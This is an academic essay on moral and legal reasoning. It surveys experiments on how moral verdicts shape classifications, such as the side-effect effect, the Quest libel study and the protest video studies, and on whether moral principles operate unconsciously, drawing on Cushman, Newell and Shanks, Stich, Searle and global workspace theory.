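Researchers have replicated this result, usually called the side-effect effect, with different stories, with Hindi speakers and with four-year-old children. It also appears when researchers ask whether the chairman "decided" to harm or help. People who disagree about how bad it is to harm the environment also tend to disagree about whether he harmed it intentionally, which suggests that the effect comes from their moral views.

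Knobe went further in *Action Trees and Moral Judgment* (2010), arguing that moral judgement can alter a person's mental picture of an act's structure. In an act tree like Mikhail's, the effect on the environment should be on a side branch in both stories, because the profits don't depend on it. Yet Knobe had found that people are readier to accept "he harmed the environment in order to increase profits" than the same sentence with "helped". The phrase "in order to" normally marks a means, so people seem to place the harm on the trunk of the tree, as a means to the profits.

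If people need the tree to reach a verdict, and the verdict changes the tree, Mikhail's explanation is circular. But Knobe's results may require only that people mark environmental harm as bad, which they do at an early stage in Mikhail's model, before deciding whether the chairman acted wrongly. That would still mean that people evaluate some things before they have settled the facts.

### Does the chairman's badness change the picture or the answer?

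Several critics think that people represent the two stories in the same way and only answer differently. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman pointed out that we say "he didn't do it intentionally" to excuse someone. A person who thinks the chairman behaved disgracefully may therefore agree that he acted "intentionally" to avoid sounding as if she is excusing him. When Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle gave people a choice of descriptions, most preferred to say that the chairman had knowingly harmed the environment, and few chose "intentionally".

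If people call the harm intentional mainly because they lack a better word, they may never have classified it as one of the chairman's means. The similar result for "decided" doesn't rule this out, since "he didn't decide to harm it" would also sound like an excuse.

Another reply is that people have a purely factual ability to read intentions, and that anger at the chairman interferes with it. Knobe grants that such a theory could explain the data but says experiments have never supported the specific versions. In one of his own experiments, participants read about an executive in Nazi Germany who knows that a change will violate a racial identification law and doesn't care. People tend to say that he violated the law intentionally, though they would hardly blame him for it. Knobe's explanation is that people register the breach of a rule as bad before they consider whether the rule deserves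 respect.

Edouard Machery doubts that morality is involved at all. In his example, a man orders the largest smoothie in the shop and doesn't care when he hears that it now costs a dollar more. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If he hears instead that it comes in a free souvenir cup, and again doesn't care, most say he didn't get the cup intentionally. Perhaps people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a cost the agent accepts in return for something he wants. Environmental harm is a cost in this sense, and environmental improvement isn't.

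Machery's explanation removes the moral verdict but keeps an evaluation, because a person has to see something as bad to see it as a cost. The chairman case is therefore decent evidence that people's evaluations affect whether they apply the word "intentionally", but much weaker evidence that a finished verdict changes how they classify the act.

### Is the internet a newspaper?

Asking people for the same classification before and after they have a case to decide helps test whether the verdict influences it. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, did this with a libel case. Quest, a struggling software company, is suing Jack Smith, a shareholder who posted a gloomy message about it on an internet bulletin board for investors. Soon after the post, the share price collapsed and Quest went bankrupt. It later emerged that the company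 had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it.

The two sides disagree about whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, whether he broke a company regulation, and whether society should regulate speech on the internet. They also disagree about how to classify the internet. Quest compares it to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, and Smith compares it to a telephone system, which isn't.

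Before they heard of Quest, the students who took part rated statements on all six subjects from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements about conduct concerned other companies and investors. The students then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Holyoak and Simon combined each student's ratings into a score for how far he or she agreed with Quest's side:

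| Verdict | Average score before the case | Average score after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

Ratings of the comparisons shifted in the same way. At first, both groups mildly agreed that the internet was like a newspaper and that it was like a telephone system, with average ratings between 0.82 and 1.12. By the end, each group favoured the comparison that suited its verdict and rejected the other. The students split almost evenly on the case, yet 75% rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

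After making a choice, people often persuade themselves that it was right. To see whether the ratings shifted before the decision, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to delay their verdicts until another judge had ruled in a related case. While they waited, the students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. Their ratings had already shifted, and changed little after the final verdict. Holyoak and Simon conclude that the shift helps produce the decision.

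But these students had stated a leaning just before they rated the arguments, and only six of the 30 later changed sides. Some had probably already made up their minds, despite the instructions. The experiment shows that the shift comes before students give an official verdict, but it is less certain that the shift comes before they privately reach one.

In a later experiment, Holyoak and Simon tried to cause the shift themselves. Some students read that Smith had a history of honest concern for the companies he invested in, and others read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Of those who read about the dishonest Smith, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the honest one. The students' views on the other disputes also shifted, including whether the internet resembles a newspaper, which has nothing to do with Smith's character.

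Simon (2004) later summarised this as a shift in all the other inferences, even those barely related or unrelated to Smith's character. That is accurate for the combined ratings, but the separate results are less consistent. Students who read about the dishonest Smith were clearly more likely to think that his message was false and that it had ruined the company. On the newspaper question, the difference was in the expected direction but could have arisen by chance (p = 0.12). Holyoak and Simon did find a reliable indirect effect when they fitted a statistical model of the whole chain, from character to motive to verdict to comparison. But the model assumed that the verdict influenced the comparison, rather than estimating influence in both directions.

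The experiments show clearly that classifications and verdicts come to agree, but they are less conclusive about how much of that agreement the verdict causes.

### How a network settles

Holyoak and Simon explain the agreement by constraint satisfaction, a process in which many claims adjust to one another until they form a stable set. They simulated it with a computer network that works roughly like this:

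1. Each argument and each possible verdict has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted).
2. Positive links join claims that support each other, and negative links join rivals. Every link works in both directions.
3. In each cycle, every activation fades slightly, and linked claims push it up or down.
4. The cycles continue until the activations settle.

The calculation for a single claim is:

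new activation = 0.95 × old activation + push × room

The push is the sum of the neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the strength of its link. The room is the distance left to 1 if the push is upwards, or to −1 if it is downwards. Holyoak and Simon gave each argument a link of 0.1 to the verdict it supports and a link of −0.1 to the other verdict. They linked the two verdicts to each other with a strength of −0.2.

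Suppose that "newspaper" and "telephone" both start at 0.1, and that other arguments have already raised "Quest should win" to 0.2 while "Smith should win" is still at 0. These starting values are invented. If we leave out background beliefs, the first cycle gives:

- Newspaper: push = 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so its activation becomes 0.095 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.104.
- Telephone: push = 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01, so its activation becomes 0.095 − 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.084.

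The two comparisons started out equally strong, and no new information about newspapers or telephones has been added. The leaning towards Quest has made the newspaper comparison the stronger of the two. It now supports Quest more strongly than the telephone comparison supports Smith, so the gap between them grows in the cycles that follow.

In the published simulation, the imaginary student begins with weak opinions, including a slight objection to regulating the internet. After 50 cycles, the verdict for Smith has an activation of 0.92, and the network has accepted every argument on Smith's side and rejected every argument on Quest's. Similarly, in two of the three experiments with real students, their opinion on regulating the internet was the only one that reliably predicted their verdicts in advance.

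The simulation shows that a simple mechanism could produce this pattern, and Holyoak and Simon claim no more than that. They drew the links themselves and didn't try to match the students' exact ratings. Their model also leaves out how a student comes to see that newspapers bear on the case at all, which is the relevance problem again. Nosofsky's work on attention suggests one way to fill in some of the detail. A student leaning towards Quest may start to attend more to how many people can read a bulletin board, and less to how casually they write on it. The internet would then seem more like a newspaper for the same reason that the scooter seemed more like a vehicle when the attendant thought about speed.

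### Guide dogs and smartwatches

In 2019, the High Court of Ireland decided that Roderick Jones, an Australian, could not become an Irish citizen. The law required a year's "continuous residence" before the application. With the help of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the court took this to mean that an applicant could not leave the country even for a day. The Court of Appeal called that reading "overly literal" and held that people could spend up to six weeks abroad.

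Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), begin with this case and ask why people depart from a rule's wording. People may be deferring to the rule's purpose, as Fuller recommended, or they might be judging whether the person did anything wrong. Previous experiments couldn't distinguish these explanations because they used only rules with decent purposes. Flanagan and colleagues ran six studies with about 2,470 people, who were either law students in Ireland or online workers.

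In the first study, the same rules had either a decent purpose or an evil one. In one example, a king sets a speed limit either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Participants read about someone who broke the rule's wording, defeated its purpose, did both or did neither. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that he had violated the rule.

| What the person did | Rule with a decent purpose | Rule with an evil purpose |
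|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Defeated the purpose only | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Broke the wording only | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Both | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Ratings rose by about two points when the act defeated the rule's decent purpose, but changed little when the purpose was evil. Flanagan and colleagues infer that people depart from the wording for moral reasons and don't simply defer to whoever made the rule. Disapproval of the act statistically accounted for the difference. But people rated their disapproval at the end of the survey, and having just called the act a violation may have made it seem worse to them.

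A second study kept the rules' purposes decent and varied how badly the person behaved in ways the rule didn't mention. A restaurant rule against dogs, for example, doesn't mention how owners treat them. When someone broke only the wording of a rule, the average rating was 4.37 if he was blameworthy and 2.60 if he wasn't.

As with Knobe's chairman, people might have said "he violated the rule" just to express disapproval. The third study therefore let participants condemn the person separately, and told them that the imaginary city's constitution put no moral limits on its laws. The effect remained but was much smaller. For breaches of the wording alone, the averages were 4.74 and 4.06. This suggests that part of the earlier difference came from participants using the only question they were given to express their opinion of the person. In this study, the wording affected their answers far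 more than blame did.

Flanagan and colleagues then tested the effect of time. Some people had to answer within four seconds, while others couldn't answer until 15 seconds had passed. When someone had broken only the wording of a rule, 52% of the hurried group said he had violated the rule, compared with 67% of the delayed group. When he had defeated only its purpose, the figures were 43% and 26%. So people given more time followed the wording more closely, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they began with the plain meaning of the words and added moral considerations later.

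But people in the delayed group also saw the story and the rule again while they answered, and had to explain their answers in writing. Having the exact words in front of them, or expecting to justify themselves, could have made them more literal even without the extra time.

People also considered how easily someone could have guessed the rule's purpose. In a further study, a school bans phones in class, and a pupil texts her friends on a smartwatch. People were fairly inclined to say that she had broken the rule if it was meant to make pupils pay attention. They were less inclined if it was meant to stop pupils envying one another's accessories, a purpose that is harder to guess. Whether the pupil in the story actually knew the purpose made no difference. The same pattern appeared under time pressure in the sixth study.

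These results leave open whether the verdict shapes the classification. The researchers asked whether the pupil had broken the rule, but not whether a smartwatch is a phone. Someone might think a smartwatch plainly isn't a phone and still say that the pupil broke the rule in spirit. The judges in *Riggs v. Palmer* drew a similar distinction. The experiments show that moral appraisal affects whether people think a rule has been broken, but it may do so without changing the minor premise.

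### What the protesters did

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Hoffman and other colleagues, studied the minor premise directly in *‘They Saw a Protest’* (2011). All the participants in their experiment watched the same video of a demonstration. Half believed that the demonstrators were outside a clinic, protesting against abortion. The other half believed that the demonstrators were outside a campus recruitment office, protesting against the American military's policy of excluding openly gay people.

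The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, says in its post *I see “They Saw a Protest”* that the viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit the protesters had brought against the police for breaking up the demonstration. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that they had to decide whether the protesters had broken a law against intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who wanted to enter or leave the building. The jurors therefore had to classify what they saw, since shouting at someone from a yard away could be a threat or just a loud opinion.

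People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, even when they believed the protest had the same cause. People who shared an outlook also disagreed sharply if they had different beliefs about the cause. They were all reporting what the protesters did, not deciding whether abortion or the military's policy was right, yet their answers depended on whether the protesters were on their side.

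This study comes close to the test with the scooter and its two riders, because the footage was identical and only its political meaning changed. But it doesn't show that people saw different things. A viewer may have seen a man step forward and then judged him threatening, or she may have known which verdict she wanted and answered accordingly. Kahan and his colleagues describe the influence as unconscious, but the viewers' disagreement about the facts doesn't establish that.

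The viewers were ordinary citizens, and Kahan wondered whether judges would do better. For *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one, participants had to decide whether people who had left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border, and others that they were for workers building a fence to keep migrants out. Who the water was for shouldn't affect whether the containers count as litter.

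The other problem asked whether an officer had broken a law on disclosure by alerting a family-counselling centre. Kahan and his co-authors compared the answers of two groups from the public with opposing outlooks. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of one group and 53% of the other found a violation. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups diverged, and 60% of the more egalitarian and individualist people found a violation.

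The judges' and lawyers' answers to these problems didn't vary with their outlooks. The students' answers did, almost as much as the public's. The judges still divided along the usual political lines over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues think that legal training and experience give people what the jurist Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", an ability to pick out the features of a case that bear on how it should be decided. This is much like the skill of Klein's fire commanders, and seems just as specialised.

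The result is encouraging, but it doesn't resolve the worry that the video raised. The judges read short written problems in which the facts were settled, and had to say how a statute applied. They didn't have to watch the protest and decide whether the man on the pavement was threatening anyone. Their training may help them decide what "litter" means without helping them decide what they have just seen. The results also suggest that a few terms at law school aren't enough to produce the lawyers' resistance, but we can't tell from the study how they acquire it, because the students and the lawyers were different people. Those who stay in the profession may have been more even-handed from the start.

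### Bias or good interpretation?

Letting the verdict influence the classification is not always a mistake. If a reading of "sleeping" leads to a fine for Fuller's tired passenger, that is some reason to doubt the reading. The one-way picture rules out this reasoning, but the reasoning is logical, because if two premises lead to a conclusion that we have good reason to reject, we have good reason to reject one of the premises.

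Many studies find that judges' politics predict their decisions, but Kahan and colleagues point out that some laws call for moral or political judgement, and a judge who exercises it is doing her job. Researchers need to separate such judgement from the influence of loyalties that have no place in the law. The experiments with the water containers and the protest do this by changing a feature that should make no difference on any respectable reading of the rule. For example, a law against obstructing a doorway applies equally to people with good and bad causes.

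By the same standard, Smith's dishonesty could properly affect what students thought of his motives, and perhaps whether they believed his message, but not whether they thought the internet was like a newspaper. The purpose of the phone ban seems relevant to whether it covers a smartwatch, because the purpose helps determine which resemblances between watches and phones matter. An owner's cruelty to his dog is not relevant to whether a rule about dogs in restaurants applies to it.

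The cases with evil purposes are harder to interpret. Someone who ignores the king's wish to torment his subjects may be letting her feelings distort her reading of the law, or she may reasonably hold that a purpose deserves weight in interpretation only if it is worth serving. Flanagan and colleagues take their results to challenge the view, associated with Hart, that law and morality are conceptually distinct. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, since a defender of Hart can say that people sometimes misapply a law because they dislike it.

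Even when each adjustment is reasonable, a person who lets all her views adjust to one another can become too confident. A student who finds for Quest ends up with six arguments for her verdict, but they make a weaker case than six independent arguments would. Some of them support the verdict only because she was already leaning towards it, so she is partly counting the same opinion several times. She may not be able to discover this by thinking back. When Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall their original ratings, their memories were biased towards their final views. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) makes this kind of reasoning part of a wider account of bias.

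The attendant can avoid some of this by deciding whether the scooter is a vehicle separately from whether to let the midwife in. The midwife's errand is a good reason to let her in, but it doesn't affect whether her scooter is a vehicle. If the attendant lets her in because she has decided that scooters aren't vehicles, she won't be able to justify turning the boy away when he comes back to see the ducks.

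## Do the steps run without awareness?

An attendant who decides that scooters aren't vehicles because she likes the midwife probably won't notice that influence. Calling her classification unconscious could mean that she didn't experience it, that she paid it no attention, that she can't state the rule she used, or that the process was subpersonal. An experiment that supports one of these claims may not support the others.

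### Evan, Frank, Jeff and Dennis

The best-known evidence concerns people who can't state a rule. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles:

- Action: causing harm by doing something is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act.
- Intention: harm as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm as a foreseen side effect.
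- Contact: harming someone by touching him is worse than doing equal harm without touching him.

They used pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that his body slows a runaway boxcar and saves five people. Frank pushes the man off by hand, which adds contact. Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would have stopped the man from falling, so he causes the harm by omission. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track and also happens to drop a man in front of it there, so the man's death is a side effect.

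On a website, 332 people rated what the characters did in 32 such stories, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed reliably in the direction the principle predicts. The researchers then showed each person, side by side, up to five pairs of stories that the person had rated in line with a principle, and asked them to explain the difference in their ratings. An explanation counted as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even one the researchers didn't have in mind.

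| Explanations that… | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| were sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| didn't fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| expressed uncertainty about how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| blamed a slip or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

These are shares of the 526 explanations the researchers analysed, not of people, since one person could explain several pairs. An explanation could also fall into more than one row.

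Cushman and colleagues conclude that most people can consciously reason with the action principle, though they may have worked it out only when asked. The intention principle seems to guide people who can't put it into words. The contact principle falls in between, because people could often name it but didn't always want to defend it. One participant guessed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that "that view is hard to justify now". Someone who had consciously reasoned from the contact principle would be unlikely to disown it so soon, so this participant may well have discovered it by looking at her own answers.

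People explained the contact pairs nearly twice as often as the intention pairs, though the average difference in ratings was almost the same (0.47 points on the seven-point scale for contact, 0.46 for intention). This suggests that people didn't struggle with the intention pairs just because there was little to explain. That could still be part of the reason, since the average difference was no more than 0.3 points in four of the six intention pairs, and some people may have rated one story higher more or less by chance.

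The study is therefore good evidence that many people can't state something their judgements depend on, but much weaker evidence about what they experienced while judging. They had all read that Evan needed the man's body to slow the boxcar. A participant could have thought "he's using that poor man" when she read the story, and still have been unable to put it into words many stories later.

### Operative and expressed principles

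In *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006) distinguish expressed knowledge from operative knowledge, which fits these results. Expressed knowledge is what people can put into words, such as that a ball hit high follows a parabola. Operative knowledge is what a baseball player uses to run to the right spot and catch it. English speakers also know that "she's taller than he is" can't become "she's taller than he's", though hardly anyone has been taught this or could explain it. A moral principle is operative if it accounts for the judgements people make, and expressed if they cite it. Psychologists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied children's moral development through the reasons the children gave, had tended to assume that the principles people cite are the ones that account for their judgements.

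The baseball example also shows a danger in the distinction. Hauser and his co-authors think that the player's brain must be computing where the ball will land. But many researchers now think that a fielder runs so that the ball keeps rising at a steady rate in his view, and so reaches the right place without calculating its path. The parabola can describe where he ends up even if nothing in his head corresponds to it.

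The intention principle might describe people's judgements without being a rule they follow. Cushman and colleagues used "principle" for any factor that reliably changes people's judgements, and deliberately assumed nothing about the mechanism. If Cushman and Young's derived model is right, people see harm as more intended when it is a means to an end, and they can't report the rule because they have no such rule in mind, consciously or unconsciously.

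This is only a partial explanation, though. "Evan meant the man to be hit and Dennis didn't" would have counted as sufficient, and most people didn't say that either. So even if there is no unconscious rule, people seem to have had poor access to the feature that changed their judgement.

### An unseen letter

A person may also fail to notice what brought a rule to mind. Lau and Passingham (2007), in *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex*, tested whether an unseen cue could prepare people for one task instead of another. Volunteers judged either how a word sounded (whether it had two syllables) or what it meant (whether it named a concrete object). A diamond or a square shown just before the word signalled which judgement to make. Before this shape appeared, the researchers flashed a smaller diamond or square, which the larger shape hid by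 appearing around it.

People did worse when the small shape signalled the wrong task, though they could only guess which small shape they had been shown. Brain scans showed less activity in the areas used for the instructed task and more in the areas used for the other task. The effect was stronger when the small shape was harder to see, so occasional glimpses don't seem to explain the effect.

Leonard and Chiu (2007), in *What You Set Is Not What You See*, point out that Lau and Passingham found only interference, and suggest adding a neutral shape to test whether the right unseen shape can also help. They report that the scans came from 12 people, and that Lau and Passingham discarded the data of two who had seen the small shapes better in the condition meant to hide them. With so few people left, a test that finds no sign of seeing is weak evidence that nobody saw the shapes.

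Another, more mundane explanation for the slower responses is that a small diamond may make it easier to recognise the large diamond that follows. Reuss, Kiesel and colleagues (2011) raise this objection in *Unconscious activation of task sets*, though they accept that it can't explain the brain scans. To avoid it, they used one cue and sometimes hid it.

Students in one experiment saw a number and judged either whether it was odd or even, or whether it was above or below 5. The letter w or b indicated which task to do. On half of the critical trials, the letter appeared for only 30 milliseconds between strings of Greek letters. Students who saw no letter were to choose a task, and they said afterwards which one they had done. They did the indicated task 93.0% of the time when the letter was visible and 53.9% of the time when it was hidden, where chance would be 50%.

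When the researchers later asked the students to name hidden letters, the students did slightly better than guessing, which works out at about 55% correct. They could name the letter about as often as they followed it, so a few glimpses might explain their choices. Reuss and colleagues reply with a statistical estimate that a student who couldn't see the letters at all would still have been about 50 milliseconds faster on the task the letters called for. But that estimate is only about speed, so glimpses might still explain which task the students chose.

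The second experiment is better because the letter b now meant "repeat the last task" and w meant "switch". Students could no longer learn to press the left key for "w with 9" without doing either task. The 15 students could not name the hidden letters, yet they followed them 53.7% of the time, or on about 137 of 256 trials, when guessing would give 128.

In the first experiment but not the second, students were faster at a task when the hidden letters called for it. Reuss and colleagues tentatively suggest that choosing a task and preparing its particular rules are separate steps. Similarly, the by-law could come to the attendant's mind without making the attendant any quicker to apply it.

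### From two tasks to a by-law

Reuss and colleagues conclude that awareness has no functional role in activating a task. This goes too far, since people nearly always obeyed the letter when they could see it and barely did when they couldn't. (The visible letter also stayed on the screen five times as long, so awareness may not account for the whole difference.)

The experiments are also very different from a moral situation. The students had two tasks to choose from, had both in mind, and had just learnt what each letter meant. The attendant has countless norms, and nobody has told her which sights go with which norms. At most, the results suggest that an unseen trigger can nudge a person towards a rule she has already linked with it, not that she can unconsciously search her norms for one that fits.

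The attendant can also see the scooter, whereas the researchers hid what people were responding to. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) distinguishes being unaware of a cue from being unaware of how one uses it. A doctor may see every feature of a mammogram and still be wrong about how she combines them into a diagnosis. Similarly, the attendant may not know whether speed or bulk made her call the scooter a vehicle.

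Reuss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Iring Koch in which everything was visible. People switched between three tasks on instruction, and weren't told that the order repeated every nine trials. They couldn't report the order afterwards, but they slowed down when it changed. They seem to have been getting ready for tasks without knowing why. But the instructions also came in a fixed order, so people may have learnt to expect the instructions rather than the tasks.

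Leonard and Chiu add that attention may matter even where awareness doesn't. The unseen shapes may have affected Lau and Passingham's volunteers only because they were looking out for diamonds and squares. An attendant on duty is looking out for vehicles in much the same way, but the driver hunting for a short cut isn't, and might see the same gate without thinking of any rule.

Other findings suggest that these effects are flexible but fragile. According to *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task*, they extend to tasks people have not trained on. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* describes experiments that used tones as instructions, so that an unseen shape could not make them easier to recognise. According to its title, a moment of conscious pairing removed the influence.

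### Stockings, spinach and hand wipes

Newell and Shanks are sceptical about much of the research on unconscious influences. They think a fair test of awareness must meet four conditions. It should be free of outside pressures such as the wish to look good (reliability), cover what actually affected the decision (relevance), take place during the decision or straight after it (immediacy), and give people good cues for remembering (sensitivity).

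Relevance is the condition researchers most easily miss. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the rightmost pair, but said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. Newell and Shanks think these people may have been telling the truth. A shopper might go from left to right and prefer each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. She would end up with the rightmost pair, and quality would have been her reason. A person who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy is likewise aware of her reason, even if she has forgotten that her mother taught her to believe it.

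People can also respond correctly without using the experimenter's rule. Participants who learn to recognise letter strings that obey an artificial grammar often can't state the grammar, but they may be comparing each new string with strings they remember, or using parts of the rule. This is a serious problem for the argument that, since people judge as a principle says and can't state it, they apply it unconsciously. If Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory is right about moral cases, people might judge as the intention principle says just by comparing new acts with remembered ones.

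Cushman and colleagues did better than most by these standards. They reminded people of both stories and accepted any workable reason, whatever the principle under test. However, people explained their ratings only after finishing all the stories, and they had to compare two stories that they had judged separately, each perhaps for its own reason.

Newell and Shanks are harsher about claims that the unconscious can do complicated reasoning. Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had reported that 60% of people chose the best of several cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% of those who thought carefully. They took this to show that people weigh many features better when they do it unconsciously. But a review of 17 sets of data found little evidence for this advantage, and the largest effects came from the smallest samples. Newell and Tim Rakow also analysed 16 experiments and found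 strong evidence of no difference. In 2015, after the review appeared, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people and again found no advantage. The distracted people may have relied on an impression they formed while reading about the cars.

Studies of priming, in which a reminder of one thing is supposed to change what people do next, have also replicated poorly. One group reported that people who recalled something unethical they had done were more likely to take an antiseptic wipe. Newell and Shanks knew of only one published attempt to repeat the group's findings, and it consisted of four failed replications. Three groups also failed to confirm that words about old age make people walk more slowly. *The Silence of the Library*, co-written by Dijksterhuis, is also a priming study. It reported that people who expected to visit a library read aloud more softly,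 but this result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it heavily.

Huizenga and colleagues (2014), in *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?*, agree that nobody has shown unconscious decisions to be better. Others think the scepticism has gone too far. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, accept the call for better methods but not the general doubt about unconscious processes. Ingram and Prochownik (2014), in *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, argue from moral and developmental psychology that people reach decisions by a mixture of conscious and unconscious processes. They also object to letting the woman's belief about spinach hide her mother's influence. That objection seems fair in moral cases. A man may know that he distrusts a stranger's story without knowing that the stranger's accent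 is the reason, and most people would call that an unconscious influence.

Newell and Shanks explicitly set aside what the visual system does. They think it makes no sense to ask whether a brain area's computation of motion is conscious, because only people are conscious of things. So their criticism counts against the idea that the attendant unconsciously reasons about the by-law while she is busy with something else, but it doesn't apply to subpersonal processes.

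Researchers often use "unconscious" both for processes that people can't report and for those they can't control, but these are different properties. In the experiment where people judged an actor's gender, a change in who was acting on whom slowed them down. This suggests that they registered the roles without meaning to, but they may have been aware of them.

### From Helmholtz to Stich

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that perception itself depends on unconscious inference. If you press gently on the outer corner of your closed eye, you see a patch of light near your nose. Light normally reaches that part of the retina from the direction of the nose, so the visual system in effect reasons as follows:

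- Stimulation here comes from light on the nose side.
- There is stimulation here.
- So there is light on the nose side.

This has the form of Aristotle's syllogism, with a general premise drawn from experience. But knowing that your finger is causing the light doesn't make it go away, whereas in an ordinary inference a person who stops believing a premise usually gives up the conclusion.

Stephen Stich drew on this difference in 1978 when he gave the name "subdoxastic" to states that help produce a person's beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Unlike beliefs, these states are inaccessible to consciousness and largely cut off from the person's other reasoning. Suppose your mind uses a certain rule to understand English, and you believe that Chomsky is badly mistaken if that rule is correct. If you also believed the rule, you could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But you won't be led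 to that conclusion merely because your language system uses the rule.

By Stich's second criterion, the park attendant's thought "this is a vehicle" is a belief, even if she never dwells on it, because she can combine it with almost anything else she knows. She can conclude that the scooter breaks the by-law, that it may need insurance, or that her brother was wrong about scooters. Her visual processing of the wheels and motor is probably subdoxastic. On this view, a minor premise must be a personal-level state, though the agent need not attend to it, and the steps that lead to it can be subpersonal.

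Mikhail's model is harder to classify. If people believe that Frank committed an intentional battery, they should be able to use that belief in other inferences, for instance to conclude that the man's family could sue Frank. If the description leads only to the verdict "forbidden", it looks like a subdoxastic state, and Mikhail's five conversions are the same kind of processing as in the pressed-eye example. Isolation comes in degrees, so some of the steps may produce states between the two.

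### Searle's objection

John Searle thought that even this conceded too much to unconscious rules. In a 1990 paper and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued for what he called the connection principle, that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Mental states represent things under particular aspects. A man can want water without wanting H2O, though they are the same stuff.
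2. No description of behaviour or brain cells alone settles which aspect is involved.
3. While a state is unconscious, nothing exists except brain cells and what they do.
4. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only because it is able to cause a conscious thought that has it.

A rule that could never become conscious would therefore not be a mental rule. Searle compared such rules with the reflex that keeps your gaze steady when you turn your head. Evolution has shaped a mechanism that turns the eyes as far as the head turns, in the opposite direction, so they move as if following an instruction even though nobody is following one.

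Cognitive scientists mostly reply that the second step is false. Two mechanisms can give the same answers by different routes, and their errors and delays will often show which route each one takes. If people are slower to accept "he saved the five by having the train hit a man" in one story than in another, this is some evidence of how they represent the act, even if they could never become aware of that representation. Chomsky had already argued that positing unconscious grammatical rules is justified if they explain what speakers do, whether or not the rules are accessible to consciousness. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore also asked what accessible "in principle" means. If it's enough that a surgeon might one day rewire somebody's brain so that its grammar became conscious, almost anything would qualify as accessible.

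Searle could answer that timing shows which mechanism is at work, but that calling its stages "representations of a battery" is still the scientist's interpretation. This seems a real problem for some of Mikhail's labels, since "battery" and "unwanted bodily harm" might describe the same mechanism equally well. It is less of a problem for simpler claims, such as that people treat the collision as a step towards the rescue.

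The intention principle might also pass Searle's test, which requires that the state guiding people's judgements can itself become conscious. Many people who can't state the principle themselves see the point at once when somebody explains it. But they may only be learning a new truth about themselves, as English speakers do when a linguist tells them why "taller than he's" sounds wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether this is happening or the state that had been guiding them has become conscious.

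### Processors and the workspace

One psychological account of why the result of a process is often conscious when its steps aren't is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work at the same time and without consciousness. One may detect edges, another recognise faces and another find words. They compete for access to a workspace with very little room. The winning information becomes available to all the other processors at once, and on this theory, being conscious consists in being available in this way. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later linked the workspace to long-range connections between brain areas, especially at the front and sides of the brain.

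If the theory is right, separate processors deal with the scooter's wheels, its motor and its speed. The classification "a vehicle" then enters the workspace, and the attendant can remember the by-law, speak to the rider and explain herself. She doesn't know how she recognised the scooter because the earlier steps were never broadcast. This fits Stich's distinction rather well, since broadcasting would connect a classification with everything else she knows.

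The theory also suggests that a processor trained by years of practice could run without awareness, but that combining information in a new way should need the workspace. The attendant might therefore let prams through all day without conscious thought, but need it to decide whether to admit a midwife on an electric scooter.

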